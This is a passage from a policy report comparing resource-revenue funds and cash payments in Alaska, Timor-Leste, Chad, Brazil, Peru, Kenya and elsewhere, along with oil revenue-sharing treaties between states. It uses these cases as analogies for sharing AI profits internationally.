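For the following year, the governor proposed $2.37 billion for dividends, which would have left the budget about $1.5 billion short. The House began its final debate in April 2026 with a dividend of roughly $3,800, which depended on a supermajority vote to withdraw nearly as much as that shortfall from the state's main savings account. Three minority Republicans joined the majority to remove the larger dividend, and the House approved $1,500 (KMXT, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). The final dividend was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

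Cutting the dividend affects poor residents most. A $1,000 cut works like a tax of $1,000 on everyone, which is 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income. An income tax would spread the cost more fairly, but legislators would have to introduce a new tax, whereas they can reduce the dividend through the budget. The budget fight is mostly about who should pay for public services, so it does not depend on economists' findings about the dividend's effects on work and poverty.

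### Timor-Leste

Timor-Leste became independent in 2002 and set up its Petroleum Fund in 2005, with advice from Norway. Most of its oil money came from fields in the Timor Sea, where it divided revenue with Australia by treaty. Companies paid royalties, taxes and a share of production. By law, all these payments go into the fund, and the government can withdraw money only by transferring it to the state budget with parliament's approval.

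These transfers are guided by the "estimated sustainable income", which is 3 percent of the country's petroleum wealth. IFSWF's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* defines that wealth as the value of the fund plus the present value of expected petroleum revenue. If the fund held $15 billion and expected revenue had a present value of $5 billion, the sustainable income would be $600 million a year. Counting future revenue lets a country spend some of its oil wealth before it has extracted the oil, but the estimate can be wrong.

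The government can withdraw more than this amount if it explains to parliament why doing so is in the country's long-term interest. Parliament has agreed in most years since 2009. In 2025, the government withdrew $1.45 billion (Central Bank of Timor-Leste, 2026). This was more than two and a half times the sustainable income for that year, which the IMF (2025) put at 26.5 percent of the non-oil economy, or roughly $540 million.

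From its opening to the end of 2025, the fund received $25.28 billion and earned $12.03 billion on its investments, while the government withdrew $18.86 billion. That left about $18.5 billion, or roughly $13,000 per person. The fund grew slightly in 2025 because it earned $1.75 billion in a good year for markets.

The fund may not last, however. Oil production has stopped, so it now depends almost entirely on its investments. In early 2025, the World Bank's *Timor-Leste Economic Report* (2025) cited finance ministry estimates that the money could run out by 2035. The World Bank's *Timor-Leste Economic Report, September 2025* (2025) put the date at 2038, and that same month the IMF's *Democratic Republic of Timor-Leste* (2025) warned that large deficits would exhaust the fund by the end of the 2030s.

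These dates depend on future spending and returns. If the government kept withdrawing $1.45 billion a year and the fund earned its long-run average of 4.67 percent, the money would last until about 2045. The earlier dates therefore suggest that forecasters expect higher withdrawals or lower returns. New gas production could make the fund last longer, but it is not yet assured.

Timor-Leste has a serious case for spending more than the sustainable income. It is poor and has a very young population, and in 2005 it lacked roads, electricity and trained teachers. A road or a school can be worth more to such a country than a foreign bond that earns a few percent a year. Norway already had good infrastructure when it started its fund, so its citizens gave up much less by saving.

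But this case depends on the spending making the rest of the economy productive enough to replace the oil money, and there is little sign of that so far. The IMF expects the government's domestic revenue to be 12.3 percent of the non-oil economy in 2030, almost the same as the 12.0 percent in 2022. Over the same period, the sustainable income falls from 33.1 to 15.0 percent. Better schools may take longer than eight years to raise tax revenue, so these figures do not prove that the government wasted the money, but they suggest that it will face large cuts if the fund runs out in the 2030s.

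### Chad

Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world when a group of companies led by ExxonMobil planned to develop its oil in the 1990s. Because Chad is landlocked, the project needed a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres through Cameroon to the sea. The companies and their banks would go ahead only if an international development agency took part, which gave the World Bank a chance to set conditions. The World Bank Group supplied only about 5 percent of the eventual $6.5 billion cost, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009).

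The main condition was a 1999 law that committed Chad to spending most of the money on development. It covered royalties and the dividends Chad received from the project, which the companies paid into an account in London. The money from this account first repaid loans from the World Bank and the European Investment Bank. Of each $100 in royalties, the law then assigned:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
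| Future Generations Fund | $10.00 |
| The oil-producing region | $4.50 |
| "Priority sectors", such as health, education and roads | $72.00 |
| General budget | $13.50 |

An oversight college had to approve spending from the oil account. Its nine members included a supreme court judge, the treasury director, two members of parliament and four people from civil society. The college could object to a project but could not enforce its decisions.

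From the start, the law left a good deal of the government's oil money uncovered. It did not apply to a $25 million bonus that the companies paid in 2000, much of which the government spent on military equipment, or to the income tax that the companies would pay later.

Chad began exporting oil in October 2003, more than a year ahead of schedule, and prices rose far above the forecast of about $15 a barrel. Between 2003 and 2008, the country received almost $4.4 billion from oil, 17 times what the planners had projected. War in neighbouring Darfur sent refugees into Chad, and rebels attacked the capital in 2006 and 2008.

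In 2005, the government asked the Bank to relax the law. The Bank refused, and Chad amended the law anyway in December. The amendment abolished the Future Generations Fund, released its $36 million for the budget and made security a priority sector. On 6 January 2006, the Bank stopped new loans and suspended about $124 million in payments under existing ones, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). It also froze the government's access to the London account.

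In a new agreement that July, the Bank accepted the end of the Future Generations Fund, and Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its whole budget on priority sectors, which this time excluded security. In 2007 it spent only about 58 percent on them, mainly because military spending rose sharply. The Bank asked for its money back in August 2008. Chad repaid the remaining $65.7 million on 5 September, and the Bank's role in managing the oil revenue ended.

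The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group concluded that the Bank's involvement improved environmental protection and probably raised spending on priority sectors. The small share for the producing region was comparatively well spent. But Chad fell behind on every major measure of governance between 2000 and 2007. The spending targets gave officials a reason to spend quickly without checking quality, because an overpriced road counted towards them as much as a good one.

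### Why the World Bank could not hold Chad to the law

The Bank had the most power before the companies built the pipeline, because they wanted the Bank as a partner. Afterward, the Bank could no longer stop the project by withdrawing. This resembles the obsolescing bargain between governments and mining companies, except that here the lender lost its power too.

High oil prices then made the penalties small relative to Chad's oil revenue. The suspended payments came to $124 million, but Chad received $1.2 billion from oil in 2007 alone. The $65.7 million it repaid in 2008 was less than two weeks of that year's oil revenue. A government that depends on aid may accept a lender's conditions on its oil money, but it has much less reason to do so when oil brings in several times as much as the aid.

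The London account should have been a stronger safeguard because it held the oil money itself. Freezing it brought Chad back to negotiations within about two months. But the account depended on the companies continuing to pay into it, and they stopped for a while at Chad's request. They had wells and a pipeline in the country, so they could not risk a serious conflict with its government. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group mentions unconfirmed reports that the government threatened to nationalise the companies' assets.

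Chad's government blamed the war for its decision, and the war was part of the reason, because a president facing an armed rebellion will put military spending ahead of saving. But the government had already bought military equipment with the 2000 bonus, three years before the Darfur war began. It said it had arranged the purchase before the agreement with the Bank, which is possible, but the purchase still suggests it was never very committed to the plan.

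The evaluators thought that a more flexible law might have worked somewhat better, but that no design would have succeeded without the government's commitment. They may be too pessimistic about design, since nobody tried giving ordinary Chadians a direct reason to defend the law. The Bank briefly considered paying part of the oil money to citizens but rejected this as impractical and too great an intrusion on Chad's sovereignty. Such payments might have created public support for the law, as the dividend did in Alaska, but the money might equally have disappeared in a country with few banks and a weak state.

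The lender's problem could easily recur with AI. Suppose a country that hosts a leading AI company promises other countries a share of its tax revenue in return for their support while the industry is small. If the revenue turns out to be 17 times the forecast, the promise becomes much more expensive to keep, and a penalty that seemed large at the start may no longer deter the host country from breaking it. The penalty would have to grow with the revenue to remain effective, for example by restricting the company's access to the other countries' markets.

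### Which savings survived

The table compares the latest withdrawals. For Norway, it sets the plan for 2027 against the fund's value in September 2026.

| Fund | Withdrawal | Share of the fund | Who can lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | NOK 616 billion, 2027 plan | 2.8% | A majority in parliament |
| Alaska | $3.8 billion, fiscal year 2026 | 4.2% | The legislature for earnings, but only voters for the principal |
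| Timor-Leste | $1.45 billion, 2025 | 7.9% | Parliament, after an explanation from the government |
| Chad | $36 million, from the December 2005 amendment | 100% | Parliament |

The strictness of the written rule does not explain these results. Chad had the most detailed law and the most outside supervision, yet its savings disappeared first. Norway's guideline is not a law, but most parties have accepted it for 25 years, and rivals would criticize a government that openly broke it. In Timor-Leste, parliament could enforce the limit but has regularly voted to exceed it. Publishing the figures has not stopped this. The fund's 2024 annual report, available from La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese research group, lists the sustainable income beside the actual withdrawals.

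Saving rules seem to last when voters or parliaments want to defend them. In Norway, opposition parties have an interest in stopping a government from spending the fund to win an election, since they may need the money when they take power. In Chad, the president had just removed his own term limit, so he had little reason to save for a successor. The public may also support only part of a system. Alaskans strongly defended their yearly dividend in 1999, but large dividends can drain the savings.

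### No share for other countries

None of these governments owes people abroad a share of its fund. The Norwegian people own Norway's fund, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026), and the government and parliament act for them. The fund invests abroad, including in large AI companies, but does so to earn money for Norwegians. Chad's London account did pay foreign lenders first, but those payments were for a debt and would have ended once Chad had repaid it.

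Norway sends a lot of money abroad through its ordinary budget. For 2027, the government proposed NOK 85 billion for Ukraine, according to the governing Labour Party's page *Arbeiderparti-regjeringens forslag til statsbudsjett* (2026). That equals about 0.4 percent of Norway's petroleum fund. The country also usually gives around 1 percent of its national income in development aid.

Oil wealth makes Norway's foreign aid easier to fund, but no rule of the petroleum fund requires it. Sweden has no oil and for many years gave a similar share of its income, so domestic politics probably matters more than oil. Norway's parliament sets the aid budget each year and could cut it without breaking any promise to the recipients. Recipients therefore depend on the continued support of Norwegian voters, whereas a fixed share of Norway's petroleum tax would give them income they could plan around and grounds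 to complain if it stopped.

### Good rules or good institutions

Norway had capable institutions before it found oil, which may explain both why it created a good fund and why it kept it. Timor-Leste adopted a fairly similar system, with all the oil money in one fund and withdrawals through parliament, but got a different result. Timor-Leste also had far greater needs and almost no other revenue, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of institutions.

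Alaska offers a better test because two of its rules operated under the same voters, courts and legislature. When oil revenue fell, legislators abandoned the dividend formula, which was an ordinary law, but did not spend the principal, which the constitution protects. This suggests that a rule's legal form can matter even where institutions stay the same. But this is only one case, and Alaskans may have protected the principal in the constitution because they already cared more about preserving it.

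## Natural experiments on oil money and cash payments

Economists first studied the effects of resource money by comparing countries. More recently, they have used natural experiments and randomised trials within single countries.

### The resource curse

The resource curse is the finding that countries rich in oil or minerals often grow more slowly or are less democratic. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner made the economic part well known in the 1990s. They found that countries whose raw-material exports were large relative to their economies around 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. Michael Ross (2001) found a link between oil and authoritarian government. Oil exports can push up the exchange rate, which makes a country's other exports too expensive. A government with oil money also needs less tax from its citizens and may listen to them less, a danger that some writers now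 see in AI.

Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik (2006) argued that the average hides two groups of countries. In their theory, talented people can either run productive businesses or try to grab a share of the resource money. Where courts and officials are weak, grabbing pays better, so a boom draws people out of production. Where they are strong, a boom simply adds to income. Using data on 87 countries from 1965 to 1990, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik estimated the effect on yearly growth, in percentage points:

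Effect on growth = (−14.34 + 15.40 × Q) × R

By one estimate, if a country's institutions score 0.5 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, raw-material exports equal to 10 percent of its economy slow growth by about 0.66 percentage points a year. That leaves income per person about 15 percent lower after 25 years. Institutions may well decide whether such exports slow growth, but only 15 of the 87 countries studied scored above 0.93, the level at which the estimated effect disappears.

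Later researchers questioned the correlation itself. Suppose two countries each export $2 billion of oil a year, but one has an economy of $20 billion and the other, whose factories have failed, has an economy of $5 billion. Oil exports equal 10 percent of the first economy and 40 percent of the second, so oil appears to go with poverty even if it didn't cause the factories to fail. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte (2008) instead used the estimated value of resources in the ground, and found that countries with more of them grew faster. That measure has a weakness too, because companies explore more in well-run countries and so find more there. Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad (2009) pointed out that many oil producers had become rich before the period most studies cover, so their slow growth afterwards is weak evidence of whether oil helped them overall.

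The dispute about democracy is similar. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no sign that rising oil income made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments nationalised foreign oil companies and began keeping much more of the rent. If they are right, the danger comes from the money governments receive rather than from oil itself, and a treaty that sent governments large sums from AI could carry the same risk.

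### Oil royalties in Brazilian towns

Brazil offers a cleaner test. Its coastal municipalities receive royalties from the offshore oilfields that face them, but the rigs are far out at sea, and Petrobras, the state-controlled company that runs them, buys little from these towns. The oil therefore affects local people almost entirely through the municipal budget.

Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, compared 31 coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had no oil, each made up of one or more municipalities. After adjusting for location, they found that the two groups had similar schooling, housing and sanitation in 1970, before most of the discoveries. The table compares what local governments reported spending from each extra real (100 centavos) of oil revenue with what household surveys and official records showed.

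| Use | Reported spending | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban services | 18 centavos | More rubbish collection, but also more people in slums, and no clear change in water, sewage or electricity connections |
| Education | 14 centavos | About three more teachers and two more classrooms by 2005 for every million reais |
| Transport | 13 centavos | Slightly fewer paved roads |
| Health | 10 centavos | No clear change in the number of hospitals or clinics |
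| Payments to households | 5 centavos | No clear change |

Even the gain in education disappeared when Caselli and Michaels looked at changes over time instead of levels. They also calculated that if mayors had divided the money equally among residents, income per person would have risen by one real for every real of revenue per person. Instead, average income showed no clear change, and the poorest fifth gained about ten centavos.

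Caselli and Michaels suspect that mayors stole much of the money or used it to buy votes, but their evidence is circumstantial. In 2008, senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest oil producer, faced accusations of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. In a survey there four years earlier, 66 percent of respondents underestimated the town's monthly oil income, which would make it harder for them to notice missing money.

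Excluding the two areas with the most oil leaves the estimates about the same but makes them much less precise. Some projects might also have needed more time, although these areas had been receiving oil money for years and hiring teachers doesn't take long.

Later discoveries gave similar results. In *Winning and Losing the Resource Lottery*, Katovich compared 48 municipalities with major finds off their coasts, announced between 2000 and 2017, with places where companies drilled but found nothing big. In the municipalities that received the expected money, revenue per person was 88 percent higher after ten years, but public services were worse than in the comparison group.

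By 2017, only 18 of the 48 had received at least half of what they could have expected. Where the money never came, total revenue per person fell by 45 percent and investment by 76 percent compared with places that had no discovery. Voters were less likely to re-elect politicians when oil income fell short, and the turnover may have made it harder for local governments to adapt. Promising poor countries a share of AI profits before there are any could likewise leave them worse off than if they had been promised nothing, should the profits not arrive.

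### Corruption and federal transfers

*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) helps explain how extra money can corrupt a local government. It studies transfers funded by federal income and industrial taxes, not oil. Brazil's federal government pays a municipality more once its population passes certain thresholds, starting at 10,189. A town of 10,200 people is practically the same as one of 10,100 but should receive a noticeably larger payment. Since 2003, the government has also audited municipalities chosen by public lottery, so Brollo and colleagues could compare what auditors found on either side of each threshold.

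A 10 percent increase in transfers raised the share of municipalities with any corruption by 4.7 percentage points and the share with severe violations by 7.3 points. The share of the mayor's opponents with a college degree fell by 2.7 points. The mayor's chance of re-election nevertheless rose by 4 points.

Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters see public services but not theft. With a larger budget, a mayor can steal more and still provide the services that voters expect. The chance to steal more also attracts less able candidates, and a mayor who faces weak opponents can get away with stealing more. Residents may still benefit, since an earlier study by Stephan Litschig found that the same kind of transfer increased spending on schools and improved literacy. Auditors count irregularities but don't measure how much of the money was lost.

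These results come from towns with fewer than about 51,000 people, where local taxes supply only 6 percent of revenue. Oil money could be worse than ordinary transfers, because voters may find it harder to estimate how much there is. Caselli and Michaels found signs that oil revenue did less for health, education and household income than other revenue did, but other differences between the municipalities could explain that.

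### Mining revenue in Peru

Peru has had better results. Under a 2005 law, the central government returns half of the tax revenue from large-scale extraction to regional and local governments. Out of every $100 it collects, $5 goes to the district with the mine, $12.50 to municipalities in the same province, $20 to municipalities across the region and $12.50 to the regional government. Among districts without a mine, poorer ones get more. Municipalities must spend the money on public investment, but they can carry unspent money over to later years.

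*Resource Windfalls, Public Expenditures and Local Economies* (Bancalari and Rud, 2024) compares the roughly 1,600 districts with no extraction of their own, whose payments between 2006 and 2018 rose and fell with mines elsewhere in their province or region. Neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a regional border could receive very different sums, and the results held when the comparison included only districts along those borders.

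Municipalities invested about 80 cents of each dollar. When public spending rose to 2.7 times its previous level, the chance that a rural household was poor fell by 11 percentage points. A more typical increase of about 80 percent would imply a fall of 6 or 7 points. A later version, *Resource Windfalls, Public Expenditure and Local Economies* (Bancalari and Rud, 2026), estimates that each extra dollar of spending raised local output by about $1.30, and by up to $1.60 in rural areas.

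The contrast with Brazil comes partly from what the researchers measured. Even a badly built, useless road can raise jobs and incomes, because people are paid to build it. But household income hardly rose in Brazil either, so some of the difference must be real. Peru's investment rule is one possible reason, though nobody has tested it separately. Researchers also disagree about Peru. Fernando Aragón and Hernán Winkler (2023) found no effect on poverty or access to public services at district level. Bancalari and Rud used data on individuals, covered a longer period, and excluded the mining districts.

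Of these cases, Peru's is the closest to sharing AI wealth across nations, because the money went to places that didn't produce it. But a national government collected the tax and enforced the formula, and there is no world government to do this across countries.

### Alaska's dividend and employment

A common objection to giving people money is that they will stop working. This is hard to test in Alaska because almost everyone there receives the dividend, leaving no comparison group within the state. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) therefore compares Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of states such as Utah, Wyoming and Washington that closely matched Alaska's employment between 1977 and 1981.

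From 1982 to 2014, the share of people aged 16 and over who had a job was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in its synthetic twin. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −3.0 to 3.3 points, so the dividend probably didn't cause a large fall in employment but could have caused a modest one. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 points, mostly among married women. Some may have cut their hours, and others may have started working for the first time.

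Jones and Marinescu think two effects of the dividend roughly cancelled out. Studies of lottery winners suggest that a payment this size would reduce employment by about 1.7 percentage points, but people also spend their dividends, which creates jobs in local shops and services. Feinberg and Kuehn (2018) compared Alaskans with one another and found that the dividend reduced the hours people worked. Their method can't detect jobs created across the whole state, so both results could be right. An average family received about $3,900 a year, and a payment large enough to live on might have a very different effect.

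### Iran's national payments

Iran's payments were much larger relative to people's incomes. In 2011, the country started making monthly cash deposits into accounts covering more than 70 million people, according to *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018). The payments equalled 28 percent of median household income per person and compensated people for the sudden loss of energy subsidies. Iran had previously shared its oil wealth through cheap fuel, which favoured people who used a lot of it.

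Everyone got the same amount, which raised a poor family's income by a larger share than a rich family's. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei followed families over time to see whether those whose incomes rose by the largest share worked less. They found no sign of this, and women and self-employed men worked more, as Phenomenal World's *COMPENSATION TREATMENT* reports. The comparison is imperfect because energy prices rose at the same time and may have affected poor and rich families differently. In related research on consumption, which the Economic Research Forum presented at its annual conference, poor families ate more protein and vitamins.

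Because Iranians now paid much more for energy, their net gain was less than 28 percent. In a summary for the International Growth Centre (IGC), Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei argue that raising energy prices was a good way to fund the payments, because it reduces waste, whereas higher income taxes can discourage work. A serious design flaw was that the government did not raise the payments in line with prices, so high inflation soon wiped out much of their value.

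### The basic income trial in Kenya

In Kenya, researchers chose at random which villages would receive money, so it's easier to be confident that the payments caused the results. The American charity GiveDirectly promised people in some villages the equivalent of about $50 a month for 12 years. The first results compare about 5,000 recipients with nearly 12,000 people in other villages, according to Michigan Public (2023). Villagers elsewhere received either a single lump sum or monthly payments for only two years.

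*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports the main published results, which cover the first two years. Villages with the long-term income had more businesses, and those businesses earned more. People worked about as much as before, but moved from working for employers to working for themselves. OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reports that lump-sum recipients did even better at starting businesses, probably because it's hard to buy a shop's stock with a small monthly payment. Two years of results can't show whether people will keep these gains, or what they will do as the 12 years of payments run out.

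Other studies of GiveDirectly's work in Kenya are sometimes confused with this trial. In one, infant mortality fell by 48 percent in households that received cash, according to TIME (2026). In the follow-up to another, recipients were still spending about 12 percent more than similar households years later, according to GiveDirectly, which has an interest in good results. Independent evidence is also positive. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, summarises an analysis of 115 studies in low- and middle-income countries, which found that unconditional cash improved ten of thirteen outcomes, including income and school enrolment, and that recipients worked more.

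### Paying people directly

No study has compared giving the same money to governments in some places and to residents in others, so the case for direct payment rests on comparing different countries. The results still consistently show that how money is delivered affects who gains. Cash payments reliably reached household budgets, while money sent to local governments helped residents a lot in Peru and very little in Brazil. Paying people directly seems most useful where voters can't see how much their government receives.

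Cash payments can also work across borders. In Malawi, GiveDirectly is paying up to 230,000 adults about $700 each, roughly the country's annual output per person (Knight, 2026, *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*). If it reaches all of them, recipients will get about $161 million of the $198 million budget as cash.

Payments have to be large enough to justify the cost of finding the recipients. Seabed mining might yield nine cents per person a year, less than it would cost to deliver. The tax on half of NVIDIA's profit in the earlier example would raise about $120 billion a year. If the United States gave all of it away, that would be about $15 a year for each person in the world, or $120 for each of the poorest billion.

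The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Without a reliable register, some people will collect twice and others will get nothing. Double payments may be tolerable, since even if one name in five were false, 80 cents of every dollar would still reach real people. Leaving people out is worse, because those without papers are often the ones who need the money most. A charity can register people village by village, but registering a whole country is slow without the government's help.

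A government can block that help by keeping the payer out, or offset it by cutting its own spending in the same places. The World Bank dropped the idea of paying Chadians directly, partly because doing so would have intruded on Chad's sovereignty. A treaty could hold a country's share in trust until its government allowed the payments. This would give a poor government a reason to agree but put little pressure on one with plenty of oil money, and ordinary people would go without while the money was held. An elected government might also reasonably object to foreigners deciding how to use its country's share.

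Even a perfect payment system would leave some needs unmet. People in the Malawian village of Kamala have used their money to buy sewing machines, goats and the area's first refrigerator, but none of them could buy a road or a hospital. Cash can pay for a pregnant woman's journey to a clinic, which may be one reason infant deaths fell in Kenya, but this requires a clinic to exist already.

One answer is to pay people the money and then tax some of it back. Residents would then know how much their government had taken and might watch more closely how it was spent. Luis Martínez (2023) found some support for this in Colombia, where extra local tax revenue improved public services more than the same amount of oil royalties. But collecting small taxes from people who mostly use cash is expensive, and voters may reject them. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, two years before it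 paid the first dividend, and has not brought it back.

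## Treaties that divide oil revenue between states

Peru's districts receive money from mines elsewhere because the national government collects the tax and enforces the formula. Countries have no government above them, so they have to agree on a split themselves. A few pairs of states with overlapping seabed claims have done this.

An offshore field costs billions of dollars to develop, and companies rarely spend that much where a second government might later reject their licence. Each claimant can therefore hold up the other's development just by maintaining its claim. A state that wants all the revenue may settle for part of it because it would otherwise get none.

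Article 82 of UNCLOS is the exception. It requires coastal states to pay for what they extract from the continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles, even though the recipients have no claim to the oil and cannot stop anyone from pumping it.

| Arrangement | Split | Reason | Joint body | Treaty to first revenue | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timor Sea, 2002 | 90% Timor-Leste, 10% Australia | Overlapping claims | A joint authority, later Timor-Leste's regulator | 2 years for the main field | Most of the $25 billion that Timor-Leste's fund has received |
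| Greater Sunrise, 2018 | 70% or 80% Timor-Leste, the rest Australia | The field straddles the new boundary | Timor-Leste's regulator, under a board from both countries | At least 16 years | Nothing |
| Malaysia and Thailand, 1979 | 50% each | Overlapping claims | Malaysia–Thailand Joint Authority | 26 years | Probably billions of dollars each |
| Nigeria and São Tomé and Príncipe, 2001 | 60% Nigeria, 40% São Tomé | Overlapping claims | Joint Development Authority | 4 years to the first bonus, no production | About $78 million to São Tomé |
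| Article 82, 1982 | Up to 7% of output to other UNCLOS members | The price of a wider shelf | The ISA, which passes the money on | At least 54 years | Nothing |

### The Timor Sea

In 1989, Australia and Indonesia, which then occupied East Timor, agreed to split the oil revenue from a disputed area equally. On 20 May 2002, the day it became independent, Timor-Leste replaced that deal with a treaty that gave it 90 percent of the revenue from a joint petroleum area and Australia 10 percent.

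The split was less generous to Timor-Leste than it looks, because a line midway between the two coasts would have put the whole joint area on its side. Two months before the treaty was signed, Australia had withdrawn from international courts' jurisdiction over its sea boundaries, so Timor-Leste could not ask a judge to draw that line. Timor-Leste also urgently needed the money. The main field, Bayu-Undan, began producing in 2004 and supplied most of the oil money in Timor-Leste's Petroleum Fund. If Australia's tenth yielded revenue at the same rate as Timor-Leste's share, it came to less than $3 billion, though Australia also gained jobs and taxes from the plant in Darwin that processed the gas.

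The two countries disagreed much more strongly over Greater Sunrise, a pair of gas fields that lie mostly outside the joint area. A 2003 agreement would have given Timor-Leste 90 percent of the revenue from the one-fifth of the fields inside the area, or about 18 percent of the total. A 2006 treaty raised its share of the total to half. In exchange, both countries agreed not to pursue their boundary claims for 50 years.

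Timor-Leste later accused Australia of bugging its cabinet offices during the 2004 negotiations, and in 2013 it began arbitration to have the 2006 treaty declared void. Australia has never officially confirmed the spying, but it prosecuted the former intelligence officer who revealed it.

In 2016, Timor-Leste turned to compulsory conciliation, an UNCLOS procedure that no state had used before. A country cannot refuse to take part, but the conciliation commission can only recommend a settlement. Australia argued that the commission had no authority to hear the dispute, lost, and then negotiated. In March 2018, the two countries signed a new treaty setting a boundary that the Permanent Court of Arbitration described as "comprehensive and final". The non-binding procedure worked partly because Australia was urging other countries to follow UNCLOS in the South China Sea, and ignoring it in its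 own dispute would have been embarrassing.

The 2018 treaty gives Timor-Leste 70 percent of the government revenue from Greater Sunrise if a pipeline takes the gas to its own coast, and 80 percent if the gas goes to Australia. The extra 10 points would compensate Timor-Leste for losing the processing plant. In January 2026, Australia promised to give Timor-Leste a third of its share, according to Offshore Engineer's *Australia and Timor-Leste Push to Advance Greater Sunrise Gas Field* (2026). That would raise the Timorese share from 70 to 80 percent if the gas is piped to Timor-Leste.

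None of these percentages has produced any money, because the fields, found in 1974, remain undeveloped. This is largely because Timor-Leste wanted the plant on its south coast, while the operator, the Australian company Woodside, long preferred cheaper options. Suppose production could have started in 2013 under the 2006 treaty but starts in 2034 instead. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a dollar received in 2034 is worth 54 cents in 2013, so an 80 percent share from 2034 is worth the same as a 43 percent share from 2013. That is less than the 50 percent Timor-Leste had already secured. The comparison leaves out the permanent boundary that Timor-Leste gained in 2018, and a plant at home might be worth some delay. But holding out for better terms was expensive for a country whose savings may run out in the 2030s.

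In September 2026, Timor-Leste's petroleum minister said the final round of talks with Australia was over and that he hoped for an investment decision on the Greater Sunrise gas project by 2029 (Asian Oil and Gas, *Greater Sunrise Gas Project Targets 2029 Investment Decision*, 2026). The next month, Woodside agreed to sell its 33 percent stake in the project to Timor GAP, the Timorese state oil company. Lowy Institute's *Greater Sunrise* puts the price at up to $200 million, most of it payable only if the project reaches production. Earlier sales by Shell and ConocoPhillips imply that Woodside's stake is worth nearly twice that.

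Timor GAP will own the whole project once it also completes its purchase of Osaka Gas's 10 percent. Offshore Engineer's *Woodside Exit Sends East Timor Searching for Greater Sunrise Partner* (2026) reports that it doesn't want to operate the fields alone, and that a government adviser said it was looking for an experienced company so that gas could flow by 2034. Timor-Leste can now choose where to put the plant, but until it finds partners it also bears all the owners' risk, and a high share of the revenue doesn't reduce that risk.

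### Malaysia and Thailand

Malaysia and Thailand both claimed about 7,250 square kilometres of the Gulf of Thailand, partly because they disagreed about whether a Thai islet should affect the boundary. In 1979, they set the boundary dispute aside for 50 years and agreed to share equally all costs and revenue from extracting the seabed's resources. If they still have no boundary by then, the arrangement continues.

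Thailand and Malaysia found it easier to agree on equal shares than to put the agreement into practice. Thailand licensed oil companies through concessions and Malaysia through production sharing contracts, and the two governments did not settle the rules for a joint authority until 1990. They chose production sharing. Protests in southern Thailand against a pipeline and processing plant caused further delay, and the first gas arrived in 2005.

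Under the original contracts, 10 percent of the gas went to the governments as a royalty, and the companies could take up to 50 percent to cover their costs. The joint authority and the companies split the rest equally, so the two governments together received at least 30 percent. At an output of 1 billion cubic feet a day, roughly the area's peak, and a price of $5 per thousand cubic feet, their share would be about $550 million a year, or $275 million each. The two countries never settled who owns the area, but this rough estimate suggests that each has earned billions of dollars from it.

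The arrangement also seems likely to outlast its first 50 years. Asian Oil and Gas reports that the two national oil companies, PTTEP and Petronas, have signed 35-year Malaysia–Thailand gas deals.

### Nigeria and São Tomé and Príncipe

In 2001, the island state of São Tomé and Príncipe agreed to share a disputed zone with Nigeria and secured 40 percent of the revenue. It had about 140,000 people and Nigeria had more than 120 million, so a split by population would have given it about 0.1 percent. Like the other joint zones, this one divides revenue by the strength of each state's claim, not by size or need.

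Companies paid signature bonuses, one-off fees for the right to explore, before anyone knew whether the zone held much oil. A group led by Chevron agreed to pay $123 million for the first block. São Tomé received its $49 million share in 2005, equal to more than a third of the country's annual economic output. It received another $29 million in 2007.

São Tomé's attorney general reported in 2005 that the second licensing round had favoured poorly qualified companies, some with ties to Nigerian politicians. A country can lose money twice on such awards, because a weak company may pay a smaller bonus and then fail to drill. The economist Pedro Vicente (2010) compared São Tomé with Cape Verde, another former Portuguese colony, and found that people in São Tomé perceived a larger rise in corruption, including vote buying, after the oil announcements. His survey relied on people's memories of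 earlier years, so the result is less reliable than an audit, but it fits the evidence from Brazilian towns that expected oil money can do harm before it arrives.

Chevron found some oil in 2006, but not enough to develop. Later wells also disappointed, and the zone has never produced oil commercially. The treaty gave companies a clear title and attracted their investment, but it could not guarantee that they would find enough oil.

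### How far a blocking claim explains the split

These three pairs of states fit the idea that countries share revenue when each can block the other. São Tomé had almost no navy and Timor-Leste was one of the poorest countries in Asia, yet both obtained large shares from much stronger neighbours. Neither could have demanded such a share on the grounds of poverty.

The evidence is still weak, because it comes only from states that reached a deal. Thailand and Cambodia, which also have overlapping claims in the Gulf of Thailand, agreed in 2001 to negotiate joint development but never settled on a split. Each state's ability to block the other may be necessary for a deal, but it isn't enough, because it can also produce a long stalemate, particularly when politicians expect voters to punish any concession.

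It also works only on something that cannot move, and an AI developer can often train its models in another country.

### Article 82: a payment for recognised title

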